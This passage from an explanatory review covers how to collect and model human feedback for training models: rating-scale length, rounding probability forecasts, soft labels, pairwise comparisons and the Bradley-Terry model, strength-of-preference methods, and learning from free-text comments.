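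In a second set of simulations, the error grew with the number of options, and there was now a best length, which was seven options if the error grew slowly, five if it grew faster and four if it grew fastest. Sun and colleagues consider this the more realistic case and conclude that turning a Likert scale into a slider would make it drastically less reliable. However, all three versions make the strong assumption that the error is ten times as large with 20 options as with two. Someone who can't tell step 14 from step 15 on a 20-step scale may pick either, but this moves the answer by only a twentieth of the scale. For the error to grow tenfold, a longer scale would have to make people much worse at judging where they stand, for example by tiring or confusing them. In Hake and Garner's experiment, offering 101 answers had no such effect.

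Evidence from real respondents is mixed. Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a slider version of a personality questionnaire was less valid than the six-option version. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Jonas Haslbeck and colleagues that randomly assigned people to report their feelings on seven-point scales or sliders, six times a day for two weeks. Slider answers correlated more strongly with separate measures of mental health problems. Mood may shift slightly from hour to hour, so a slider may have more small differences to record there than in answers to personality questions, which ask about something general and stable.

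The best number of steps can depend on the question. *A Technique For Determining the Optimum Rating Scale of Opinion Measures*, an early paper, found that one measure had a reliability of 0.82 on a scale from −3 to +3 and 0.75 on a scale from −2 to +2, a much larger drop than Preston and Colman saw between seven steps and five. The paper also warns that other measures might need a different scale.

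Viswanathan and Sudman suggest finding out how many levels people already use when they think about an attribute. Shoppers may divide breakfast cereals into high and low in calories, yet still spread their answers consistently over a five-point scale if given one. The difference between a four and a five would then be repeatable but might not affect what they buy. In the first of their three studies, people sorted products into as many groups as they liked along a given attribute. In the other two, people used fewer points of a rating scale for attributes that had produced fewer groups. A designer can run the same sorting task in a pilot with a few dozen items. The number of groups suggests how many differences matter to people in practice, which may be fewer than they can report.

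### Rounding answers to see what is lost

A designer who has collected answers on a fine scale can test whether the fine steps hold information by rounding the answers and checking how much worse they predict the target. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) did this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers, who gave probabilities between 2011 and 2015 for 380 yes/no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

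The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100% into bins and replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its bin. They measured accuracy by squared error, averaged the errors for each question, and calculated the percentage by which rounding increased them. Two bins represent reporting only whether something is likely, and three represent low, medium and high confidence. They also tried the seven phrases recommended to US intelligence analysts, which cover unequal ranges, with narrow ones at the ends.

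| Forecasters | Average error before rounding | Official seven phrases | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | +0.5% | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | +0.8% | +3.3% | +17.8% | +48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +6.1% | +40.4% | +236.1% | +562.0% |
| Everyone | 0.153 | +0.7% | +1.9% | +11.8% | +31.4% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year. Their percentage losses are so large partly because their errors were small to start with. If someone gives 98% to an event that happens, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 92.9%, the midpoint of the highest of seven equal bins, raises the error to 0.0051, which is nearly 13 times as large but still tiny. On the median question, superforecasters' losses were more moderate, at 10.2% with seven equal bins and 141.7% with two.

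The two columns with seven categories show the effect of where the boundaries are placed. Superforecasters lost far less accuracy with the official phrases than with equal bins, because the phrases separate probabilities of 95% and above from other high probabilities. Equal bins reduced their accuracy most at the ends of the scale, but the loss was also statistically significant in the middle.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding no longer caused a detectable loss of accuracy. The average was 11.3 bins for superforecasters, and their regression gives about 3.6 for an ordinary forecaster of average accuracy. An hour of training in probability and working in a team were each associated with roughly half a bin more, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference after controlling for forecasting accuracy. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge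 that these thresholds depend partly on sample size, since a small loss is easier to detect for people who made more forecasts. People's real precision may therefore be greater than the thresholds suggest.

Rounding can also improve answers for a reason unrelated to the number of steps. When Friedman and colleagues rounded everyone's most extreme forecasts, the error on the median question fell slightly. Moving an overconfident person's answer from 100% to 92.9% reduces the penalty when they are wrong. A designer can separate this effect from the effect of having fewer steps by rounding each answer to the average answer in its bin instead of the bin's midpoint. Friedman and colleagues also tried this and reached the same overall conclusions.

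The same test works with other targets. When the target is people's opinions, the designer can check how well rounded and unrounded answers predict the same person's second answer, or other people's average answer to the item. If the fine steps hold as much information as the coarse ones, and the answers are roughly normal, rounding to the best two, three, five or seven groups should multiply the correlation by 0.80, 0.90, 0.96 or 0.98 respectively. A smaller drop suggests that the fine steps hold little information. If people think in four levels and pick a number haphazardly within each, rounding to those levels removes noise and may raise the correlation. A pilot with a few hundred answers should reveal the loss from rounding to two groups but could easily miss the loss from rounding to seven.

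Rounding can't show how people would have answered on a shorter scale, because everyone in the tournament typed a percentage. Someone choosing among three phrases may think less carefully or draw the boundaries in different places. The test also can't detect distinctions that people didn't record. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, so most forecasters were in effect using a 21-step scale.

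### What unordered categories cost

Categories such as topics, emotions or reasons for disliking a reply have no order, so a model can't learn about a rare category from neighbouring ones, as it can with the steps of a scale. Going from ten equally common categories to 20 adds at most 1 bit per label, but it halves the number of examples of each category and roughly doubles the number of parameters a linear classifier has to learn. A linear classifier with K categories and d input features has (K − 1)(d + 1) parameters, so with 768 features it has 769 for two categories, 6,921 for ten and 14,611 for 20.

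Categories are seldom equally common, and the rare ones determine how much data the designer needs. Suppose there are 20 categories, and the second is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. Out of 1,000 labels, about 278 fall in the first category and 14 in the last. Getting 100 examples of the last would take about 7,200 labels. Correcting for annotators' mistakes also becomes harder with more categories. Fully describing how often an annotator confuses each of K categories with every other takes K(K − 1) numbers, which is 20 for five categories and 380 for 20.

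Some distinctions between categories carry no information and can be dropped. If annotators switch at random between "vague" and "unclear" when they see the same reply again, merging the two lowers the entropy of the labels but loses no information about the reply, and the merged category has more examples. Since a designer can merge categories after collecting the data but can't split them, it makes sense to start with slightly too many, as long as the longer list doesn't slow people down or lead them to skip options. Categories can also be nested. For example, a person might mark a reply as factually wrong, then say whether the error is in a date, a name or a number. This gives the model an example of the broad category even when the narrow one is too rare to learn.

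### Soft labels from one annotator

A single category hides how sure the annotator was. A soft label gives a probability for every category, and people usually build one by asking many annotators for a single label each and counting the votes. But the vote count doesn't measure how unsure each annotator is. If every annotator is 51% sure that a picture shows a frog and 49% sure that it shows a toad, all of them will vote for the frog, and the soft label will give the frog a probability of 100%, however many people are asked.

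In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked each annotator for probabilities instead. They used 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images sorted into ten classes of animals and vehicles. People had disagreed about most of these pictures in an earlier project, where about 51 people gave each picture one label. The new study had 248 participants, and about six of them judged each picture. Participants named the most probable class and gave its probability, did the same for the second most probable class if they wished, and ticked any classes that the picture definitely didn't show. The researchers also asked them to consider how 100 other workers would respond, so their probabilities may combine their own doubt with a guess about other people's votes.

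Any probability left over went to the classes that the annotator hadn't ruled out. If someone gives 70% to "truck" and 20% to "automobile", and rules out the six animals, the remaining 10% is split between "airplane" and "ship". Without a way to rule classes out, the 10% would be spread over all eight remaining classes, and most of it would go to animals that the annotator knew were wrong.

Collins and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier on 7,000 pictures. They changed the labels on only 900 and kept the original single labels on the rest. The table shows each version's average log loss (in natural logarithms) on 3,000 other pictures, measured against the votes from the earlier project.

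| Labels for the 900 pictures | Annotators per picture | Annotators' time per picture | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original single label | – | – | 2.03 |
| Equal probability for all ten classes | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Counted votes | 51 | 92 seconds | 1.33 |
| Averaged soft labels | 6 | 192 seconds | 1.37 |

Six soft labels did about as well as 51 votes, and the difference was well within the margin of error. But each soft label took 32 seconds and each vote took 1.8, so the six soft labels took about twice as much time in total. Collins and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their method has an advantage once time is counted.

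The second row also makes the benefit of human soft labels look smaller. Labels that gave every class the same probability contained no information about the pictures, yet they produced about three-fifths as much improvement as counted votes. Much of the gain apparently came from making the classifier less confident about ambiguous pictures, which a designer could do without asking anyone.

Part of the 32 seconds added little useful information. Another comparison gave the classifier one randomly chosen annotator's label for a picture at a time, instead of the average. The loss was 1.28 with everything the annotators had entered, 1.30 with only their two most probable classes, each given equal probability, and 1.29 with the 51 votes. Collins and colleagues estimate that naming two classes takes about 13 seconds, or 77 seconds for six people, which is slightly less than the votes took. That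 estimate assumes that each of the five entries took the same time. The study also doesn't show how many votes were necessary, and 20 might have done as well as 51.

Soft labels helped most clearly when each picture had only one annotator. Classifiers trained on one person's soft label had a loss of 12.6 on images slightly altered to mislead them, compared with 19.2 for classifiers trained on one person's vote. But nearly 18 people could have voted in the 32 seconds that one soft label takes. The method therefore makes most sense when there are no other people to ask, as when a blind person teaches a phone to recognise their own belongings, or when few specialists can read a certain kind of scan. It also needs a short list of categories, because annotators have to tick the impossible ones and won't do that for a list of a thousand.

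## Ratings, comparisons and strength of preference

Two people can agree about which essays are good and still give them different numbers, because one rarely goes above 7 out of 10 and the other rarely goes below it. Asking each person which of two essays is better avoids this problem. But the answers don't show how much better the chosen essay was, or whether both essays were bad.

### What each format hides

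People can differ in how they space their ratings as well as in how generous they are. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine two reviewers with distorted scales. A 0.2 from the first means the same as a 0.1 from the second, but a 0.3 from the first means the same as a 0.9. A person's standards can also change over time. Someone who watches a robot learn to walk may at first sort its clumsy attempts into several levels and later rate them all as bad. The method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) allows for these changes.

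The usual correction is to subtract each person's average rating, but this needs more ratings per person than many projects have. In the invented pilot described earlier, differences between people's overall levels had a variance of 0.15, and everything else in an answer had a variance of 0.85. The average of a person's k other ratings estimates their level with an error variance of 0.85/k, so subtracting it removes 0.15 and adds 0.85/k. With five other ratings, the correction adds 0.17, which is more than it removes. With 20, it adds only 0.04. A mixed-effects model avoids this problem by correcting only partly for people who have given few ratings. Small samples may also explain why John Langford, program chair of the ICML machine learning conference in 2012, found normalizing reviewers' scores "significantly harmful", as quoted by Wang and Shah.

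Comparisons don't need this correction. A person's tendency to rate everything higher or lower by the same amount doesn't affect which of two items they choose, and neither does any other distortion that keeps the items in the same order. But a choice between two items gives at most 1 bit of information, while a seven-point rating can give 2.8. Putting ten items in order takes at least 22 comparisons, even without mistakes, because there are 3.6 million possible orders and 21 yes/no answers can distinguish only 2.1 million. Ten ratings give the same order, apart from ties. In practice, noise narrows this gap.

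Comparisons also don't show how good each item is on an absolute scale. Kharyal and colleagues point out that if a robot does badly in two clips, a person comparing them can at most call them equal. A designer who wants to know whether a chatbot's replies are good enough to use needs at least some ratings.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, designers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Every item i has a score rᵢ, and the chance that a person prefers i to j depends on the difference between their scores:

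P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The difference between two items' scores is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. A's score is 1 higher than B's if 73% of people choose A, 2 higher if 88% do, and 3 higher if 95% do. The model also predicts comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time.

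Fitting the model means finding the scores that maximise the sum of ln σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that only differences between scores affect this sum, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. If people only compare replies to the same question, the designer could add a different constant to the scores for each question without changing the sum, so a reply with a score of 3 is not necessarily better than a reply to another question with a score of 2. To score new replies, a reward model computes r from the text. Designers typically build one by replacing the last layer of a trained language model with a layer that outputs a single number.

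The model infers the size of a preference from how often people choose each item, and a single comparison can't show that. If one person has compared A with B once and chosen A, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their scores grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. This does little harm if each item appears in many comparisons. If A and B are films, for example, A may also have lost to C and beaten D, and those results limit its score even if no pair appears twice. But Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that datasets for language models typically contain only one comparison of any two replies. A reward model can then learn sizes only by pooling similar pairs. If polite replies beat curt ones in 88% of pairs, it may learn that politeness adds about 2 to a reply's score, whether or not any reader cared much about it.

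Whitfill and Slocum also argue that how often people choose a reply shouldn't be used to infer how much they care about the difference. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100%, so the model assigns the same size to both improvements. Choice frequency shows how reliably people agree on which reply is better, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters to them.

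Some choice frequencies don't fit any set of scores. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases, fitting finds the closest approximation to the true choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. A designer can therefore change the scores by showing people different pairs.

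### How much noisy comparisons lose

Comparisons are more efficient than their 1-bit limit suggests. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) assumes that every item has one true score, within a known distance of the average, and that answers are independent. A numeric answer is the true score plus normal noise. A comparison depends on the difference between two scores, with noise of a known size and shape. The designer fixes the pairs in advance so that they connect all the items. Under these assumptions, the error that the best method can guarantee changes at the same rate in both formats as the number of answers or items grows, and differs only by a constant factor. After adjusting for that factor, the format with less noise per answer is therefore better, regardless of the number of items or answers.

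The constant factor can still be large. Suppose people perceive the difference between two items with normally distributed noise, and either report the perceived difference as a number or say only which item seemed better.

| True difference, in standard deviations of the noise | People who choose the better item | Comparisons that equal one numeric difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.3 |
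| 2 | 98% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 69 |

Comparisons of similar items lose only about a third of the information. When the items are far apart, the estimated size of the difference depends on the few people who disagree with the majority, as with any lopsided yes/no question. Shah and colleagues therefore have to limit how far apart the scores can be; without a limit, the worst-case error is infinite.

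Most designers, though, would be choosing between comparisons and ratings of single items. If n answers are spread evenly over d similar items and all their pairs, the variance of each item's estimated score is about

v_r × d/n for ratings, and (π/4) × v_c × d/n for comparisons

Here v_r is the noise variance of one rating and v_c is the noise variance of one perceived difference. Each comparison involves two items, which halves the variance, but recording only which item is preferred, and not by how much, multiplies it by π/2. In the pilot example, ratings from different people have a noise variance of 0.80. If a comparison is only as accurate as two separate ratings by the same person, v_c is 2 × 0.65 = 1.30, and comparisons need about 1.3 times as many answers as ratings. Comparisons need fewer answers than ratings if judging items side by side reduces v_c by more than a fifth. If reading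 two items makes each answer take twice as long, v_c has to fall by about 60% before comparisons save time.

The choice of pairs also affects accuracy. If people compare each of 30 similar items only with the next one on a list, the squared error is about ten times what it would be with comparisons spread over all pairs. This is because the errors add up along the list, which doesn't happen with ratings.

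### What badly calibrated ratings still reveal

Ratings can be worth more than the order they imply even when people's scales are unknown, contrary to what many researchers believe. Wang and Shah prove this with an extreme case. Two reviewers each rate one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer turns an item's true value into a score through a strictly increasing function of any shape, possibly chosen by an adversary. Since neither reviewer sees both items, a method that uses only order has to guess which item is better, and will be right half the time.

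Picking the item with the higher score may be no better. If the lenient reviewer always scores between 0.6 and 1 and the strict one between 0 and 0.4, the lenient reviewer's item always wins, and it is the better item only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule beats guessing for all possible scales. But a randomised rule does. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

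(1 + w(gap)) / 2

where the gap is the difference between the two scores, and w is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to but not including 1, such as gap/(1 + gap).

Suppose the lenient reviewer gives an item of true value x a score of 0.6 + 0.4x, the strict reviewer gives it 0.4x, and the two items have true values of 0.9 and 0.4. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.96 and 0.16, a gap of 0.80 in the right direction. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.76 and 0.36, a gap of 0.40 in the wrong direction. The rule is right 72% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second, which averages 54%.

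The advantage is small, and the theorem sets no minimum for it. The advantage almost disappears if reviewers give nearly the same score to everything. The example also doesn't show that ratings beat comparisons made by one person, since nobody in it compares the two items. Wang and Shah limit their claims to careful work such as peer review. They say that on quick crowdsourced tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and that rankings are often faster to give.

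The two results are compatible because they concern different faults. Shah and colleagues study random noise on a scale that everybody shares, while Wang and Shah study scales that can differ arbitrarily from person to person. Comparing the pilot's person and residual variances shows which fault is larger, although the person variance captures only differences in how high people rate overall, not other distortions of their scales.

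### Asking how much better

A designer can also ask people how strongly they prefer the winner. On Tournesol, a platform where volunteers judge which online videos deserve wide recommendation, people compare two videos with a slider that runs from 0 (the left video is far better) to 100 (the right one is far better). Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021, *Tournesol*) chose this over ratings of single videos because they worried that people would overuse the extremes, and that mathematics videos would get worse scores than others just because their reviewers were more rigorous. People may still use the slider differently, so one person's 80 may be another's 95, but everyone can agree that the middle means neither video is better.

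A model can be trained on such answers with several different losses. The standard Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is −ln σ(Δ), where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. It ignores strength of preference. This table compares the losses on an invented case in which 60 people slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B.

| Loss | Formula | Slight, strong | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
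| Standard | −ln σ(Δ) | – | A ahead by 0.41 |
| Margin | −ln σ(Δ − m) | m = 0, 2 | B ahead by 0.27 |
| Strength-weighted | −s ln σ(Δ) | s = 1, 3 | B ahead by 0.69 |
| Squared error | (Δ − s)² | s = 1, 3 | B ahead by 0.60 |

The margin loss pushes the model towards a larger score gap after a strong preference. If the gap is already 2, the standard loss has a slope of only 0.12 and hardly changes the scores, while a margin of 2 raises the slope to 0.50. The weighted loss counts a strong preference as three slight ones, which matters mainly when answers conflict. With a single comparison, both losses keep falling as the gap grows, without limit. Squared error is lowest when the gap equals the stated strength, so the model can learn the size of the gap from one answer, but it also learns any peculiarities in how people use the strength scale.

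The designer's choice of numbers can decide the result. If a strong preference counted as 1.4 slight ones instead of three, A would again come out ahead on the weighted loss.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure strength of preference in a familiar unit, money, by asking people how much they would pay for the better reply. They first proved that no method using only comparisons between answers to the same question can select the preferred model for every possible set of preferences and available models. Suppose one language model gives a better answer to a medical question, and another gives a better answer to a question about style. Two developers agree on which answer to each question is better but disagree about which question matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any such method would give both developers the same model, even though they prefer different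 ones.

This worst-case result doesn't show how often comparisons lead to the wrong model, and it doesn't apply when one available model is best on every question. But trade-offs do occur. In an ordinary training run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, 27 of 100 held-out examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. A designer who knows which questions matter most can handle some trade-offs without asking anyone, for example by counting each medical question ten times.

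Whitfill and Slocum also prove that willingness to pay is sufficient to find the best model, provided the answers are accurate and cover all questions and replies. To test the idea, they built a dataset called CardinalPrefs, hiring five labelers to compare more than 25,000 pairs of replies from two existing datasets. Labelers picked the better reply and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. In part of the data, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The researchers divided each labeler's answers by their standard deviation to adjust for how freely different people spend. The labelers reported that giving these values added roughly 6–10% to the time per comparison.

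The researchers then compared two ways of training a language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model, without a separate reward model, and uses only the direction of each preference. Their cardinal version uses squared error on the stated values. Its error on held-out answers was 55.92% lower than DPO's.

That figure probably exaggerates how much the stated values add. Whitfill and Slocum measured the error on the willingness-to-pay scale itself, which only the cardinal version had learned to predict. DPO's score differences can rank every pair correctly and still have a large squared error if they are too spread out. If they varied as much as the stated values and correlated with them at 0.2, shrinking them would reduce the squared error by 40% without any new data. A correlation is a fairer measure because rescaling doesn't affect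 it. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, propose a correlation that compares the sizes of true and predicted differences and ignores their direction.

It's also unclear what the stated values mean, because no money changed hands. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between paid and unpaid answers, but their labelers were pricing replies to other people's questions. Labelers agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the values contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution has thinner tails than a logistic curve, but the model describes the noise in repeated choices between the same two items, not the distribution of strengths across different pairs.

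The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment with pairs of models that differed on only three questions. Labelers judged the replies to each question and then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, the cardinal method favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, and in those the cardinal method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33% (both could be right if the labeler had no preference). Comparisons alone were therefore usually enough in this setting. The cardinal method's advantage may be inflated, because the researchers piloted several set-ups and expanded one that looked promising.

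Full training on the human answers gave weaker results. DPO favoured the preferred reply in 51.1% of held-out pairs and the cardinal version in 51.6%, both barely above chance. Weighting pairs by the stated values raised these figures to 52.8% and 56.7%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. These results depend heavily on how close training keeps the model to its starting point. One alternative setting changed the unweighted figures to 50% and 65%, and another lowered both to 34%. In a separate simulation, the cardinal version earned 50% more reward than DPO, but an existing reward model supplied the strengths of preference, without any human error.

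### Strength without a number

The impossibility proof covers only comparisons between replies to the same question. People could also say whether the better medical answer matters more than the better style. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking such differences determines everything about the scores except their zero point and unit. Their method, ResponseRank, constructs these rankings from indirect signs of strength, such as how quickly people choose, because they often choose faster when they strongly prefer one option.

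A fast answer from a slow reader may still take longer than a hesitant answer from a fast one. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within groups, such as all the answers by one annotator. It sorts each group's comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds a dummy entry with a gap of 0 at the end. With two comparisons whose predicted gaps are Δ₁ and Δ₂, the probability of the observed order is

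e^(Δ₁) / (e^(Δ₁) + e^(Δ₂) + 1) × e^(Δ₂) / (e^(Δ₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator is the dummy entry. Training raises this probability, which makes both gaps positive and the first larger than the second. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61–83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four crowd workers judged each pair of replies, and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Real response times gave poor results, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear improved on the Bradley-Terry model by 0.6 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant.

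Agreement among the four annotators was the signal that worked. Using it raised the score by 3.0 points and made it possible to match the Bradley-Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement is a choice frequency, which is the information the Bradley-Terry model lacks when each pair gets only one answer. A designer with a fixed budget has to choose between collecting four judgments of one pair and one judgment each of four pairs, and the experiment doesn't show which is better. The ranking loss also has an effect of its own, since even random strengths improved accuracy over the main baseline on held-out MultiPref pairs, though not on RewardBench 2.

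### Learning from the order of ratings

A model can also use the order of a person's ratings and ignore the distances between them. Kharyal and colleagues assume that if someone rates one clip of a robot above another, they value it more. Their method, R4, draws one clip from each rating level and ranks the clips by the reward model's scores. The loss is the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. R4 uses a smooth approximation to ranking so that this loss can train a neural network. It lets clips with the same rating have different scores, whereas an older rating-based method sets boundaries between the levels in advance and pushes every clip's score towards the middle of its level.

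With simulated ratings on six robot-control tasks, R4 learned significantly faster than all four competing methods in three tasks and achieved better final results in four. Three of the competitors learned from comparisons, and since every method received the same number of labels, these three used labels that covered twice as many clips. But the simulated labels came directly from the task's true reward, so they lacked the drift and inconsistency that make human ratings hard to use.

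Kharyal and colleagues also recruited eight people, who each did one or two tasks and gave 100 ratings per task. Participants chose how many levels to use, which ranged from 4 to 12, and some levels contained only one clip. R4 still outperformed the older rating method on both tasks, and participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. However, they made no comparisons, so the study doesn't show whether ratings or comparisons work better with real people. Each reward model also learned from only one person's ratings, so the study didn't test R4 on combined ratings from people who used different numbers of levels.

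Ratings and comparisons can also train the same model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each reply a probability distribution over ratings. The chance that the first of two replies beats the second is the chance that a rating drawn from the first reply's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's. Comparisons alone don't show whether both replies are good or both are bad, so the method can add labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" that move each distribution to the correct part of the scale. These labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on model size, and lowered it on a fourth. But accuracy at picking the better reply is a poor test of these labels, which are mainly meant to show whether a reply is good in absolute terms.

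## Free-text answers and how to model them

Suppose two people each give a chatbot's reply two stars out of five. One noticed a wrong date in the third sentence, and the other found the reply too long. Their ratings are identical, so no model can learn from the ratings what to fix. If each person also writes a sentence explaining the rating, the designer learns their reasons, the passage at fault and the criteria they applied.

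The details in a comment, such as where a fault is and what kind it is, can carry more information than a rating. If a reply has 20 sentences and each is equally likely to contain the fault, naming the faulty one gives log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits. Naming one of ten equally common kinds of fault adds at most another 3.3 bits. A five-star rating holds at most 2.3 bits. But most of the information in a comment concerns its wording, and a model has to separate the wording from the judgment.

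### How text can speed up learning

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) worked out when learning from text is faster than learning from a score. In their main example, a learner looks for a hidden solution with L steps and |S| options for each step. It proposes a complete solution, gets feedback and tries again. The second column of the table shows how the difficulty grows. The last two columns come from counting the possibilities in a small case with five steps and ten options for each, which gives 100,000 possible solutions.

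| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows like | Most failed attempts | Bits in the first piece of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | \|S\|^L | 99,999 | 0.00018 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | \|S\| × L | 45 | 0.52 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | L | 5 | 3.7 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 | 16.6 |

A score is almost useless here because it's nearly always "wrong", which rules out only one solution in 100,000. Telling the learner that step three is the first wrong one confirms steps one and two and leaves only nine other options to try for step three.

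Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the *transfer eluder dimension*, the length of the longest sequence of attempts in which feedback on the earlier attempts never determines the reward for the next one to within a tolerance ε. The feedback determines that reward if any two hypotheses it doesn't distinguish predict rewards for the next attempt that differ by at most ε. It doesn't distinguish two hypotheses if one of them fits the feedback that the other would produce almost as well as any hypothesis could, with a total excess penalty of at most ε².

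The theory assumes that the learner can check a hypothesis against an attempt and a comment on it by calculating a penalty between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the comment. This check can expose a wrong hypothesis but can't prove that one is right. Comments may contain mistakes, as long as the true hypothesis still has the lowest average penalty. The learner must also know what reward each hypothesis implies for each attempt.

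Under these assumptions, Xu and colleagues prove that text is no harder to learn from than reward if the comments also distinguish between hypotheses that imply different rewards. Comments that only praise an essay's tone would fail this condition if the reward depended on accuracy. Their learning method, HELiX, has a total loss over T attempts that grows at most like T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. By this worst-case bound, halving the average loss per attempt takes 16 times as many attempts.

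People's comments can violate the central assumption. Suppose raters dislike a reply because it contradicts their politics, but write that it is too long. The hypothesis that people dislike long replies then fits the comments better than the truth does, and collecting more comments makes the learner more confident in the wrong explanation. The experiments don't test this, because their feedback came from two games, Battleship and Minesweeper, rather than from people. In those games, a language model that considered several hypotheses before each move did better than one that considered a single hypothesis.

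A problem can have a large dimension and still be easy. If the feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about the rewards for the others, the dimension can be infinite even though the learner needs only one attempt.

### The cost of predicting the wording

The most direct way to use comments is to train a language model to write them. The model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and training reduces its log loss on each one. Suppose a justification like those annotators wrote for HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of compared chatbot replies, has 65 tokens, and the model's loss averages 3 bits per token. The total loss is then about 195 bits, and the verdict on which reply is better accounts for at most one of them. Predicting the wording 1% better would reduce the loss by nearly 2 bits, which is more than the model could gain by getting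 every verdict right.

The order of verdict and explanation also matters. The total uncertainty splits in two ways:

H(verdict, text) = H(verdict) + H(text | verdict) = H(text) + H(verdict | text)

If the verdict comes after the explanation, the model can usually infer it from the explanation, so a low loss on the verdict doesn't show that the model can predict anyone's judgment of a new item. The designer should therefore put the verdict first, so that the model has to predict it from the item, and give it extra weight in the loss. Multiplying the verdict's loss by 65 would make it count about a third as much as all the wording together.

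Measuring usable information helps only partly. Subtracting the loss with the item from the loss without it removes the contribution of words unrelated to the item. But film reviews mention actors, and a model given the film's cast list will predict their names better even if it has learned nothing about the reviewer's opinion.

Comments are also harder to combine than ratings, because a designer can't average them to reduce noise. "The date is wrong" and "1987 should be 1978" make the same criticism without sharing a word, and a model that predicted one gets a high loss if the person writes the other. So predicting text is a poor choice unless the designer needs the text itself, for example to show authors what reviewers are likely to say.

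### What pretrained models have changed

The language models that Evans and colleagues trained on the slow-judgments data in 2018 overfitted because the dataset was small. A designer can now start with a model that has already learned language and many facts from other text, then train it only on how people answer.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) described 160 psychology experiments in words, including gambling tasks, memory tests and planning problems, and collected 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur. They kept the model's original parameters fixed and trained only a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

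Centaur doesn't have to learn to predict wording, because its loss counts only the tokens that record people's responses. The dataset has 254 million tokens, so if each choice is one token, responses make up about 4% of it, and the other 96% serves only as input. A designer can treat comments the same way, by giving the model one person's comment as input and scoring only its prediction of the rating that the same person or someone else gave.

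The team tested Centaur on people it hadn't seen in training. For each choice, it could use the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Its average log loss was 0.44 in natural logarithms, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave the option a person chose a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Llama did nearly as well as the specialised models even without the extra training.

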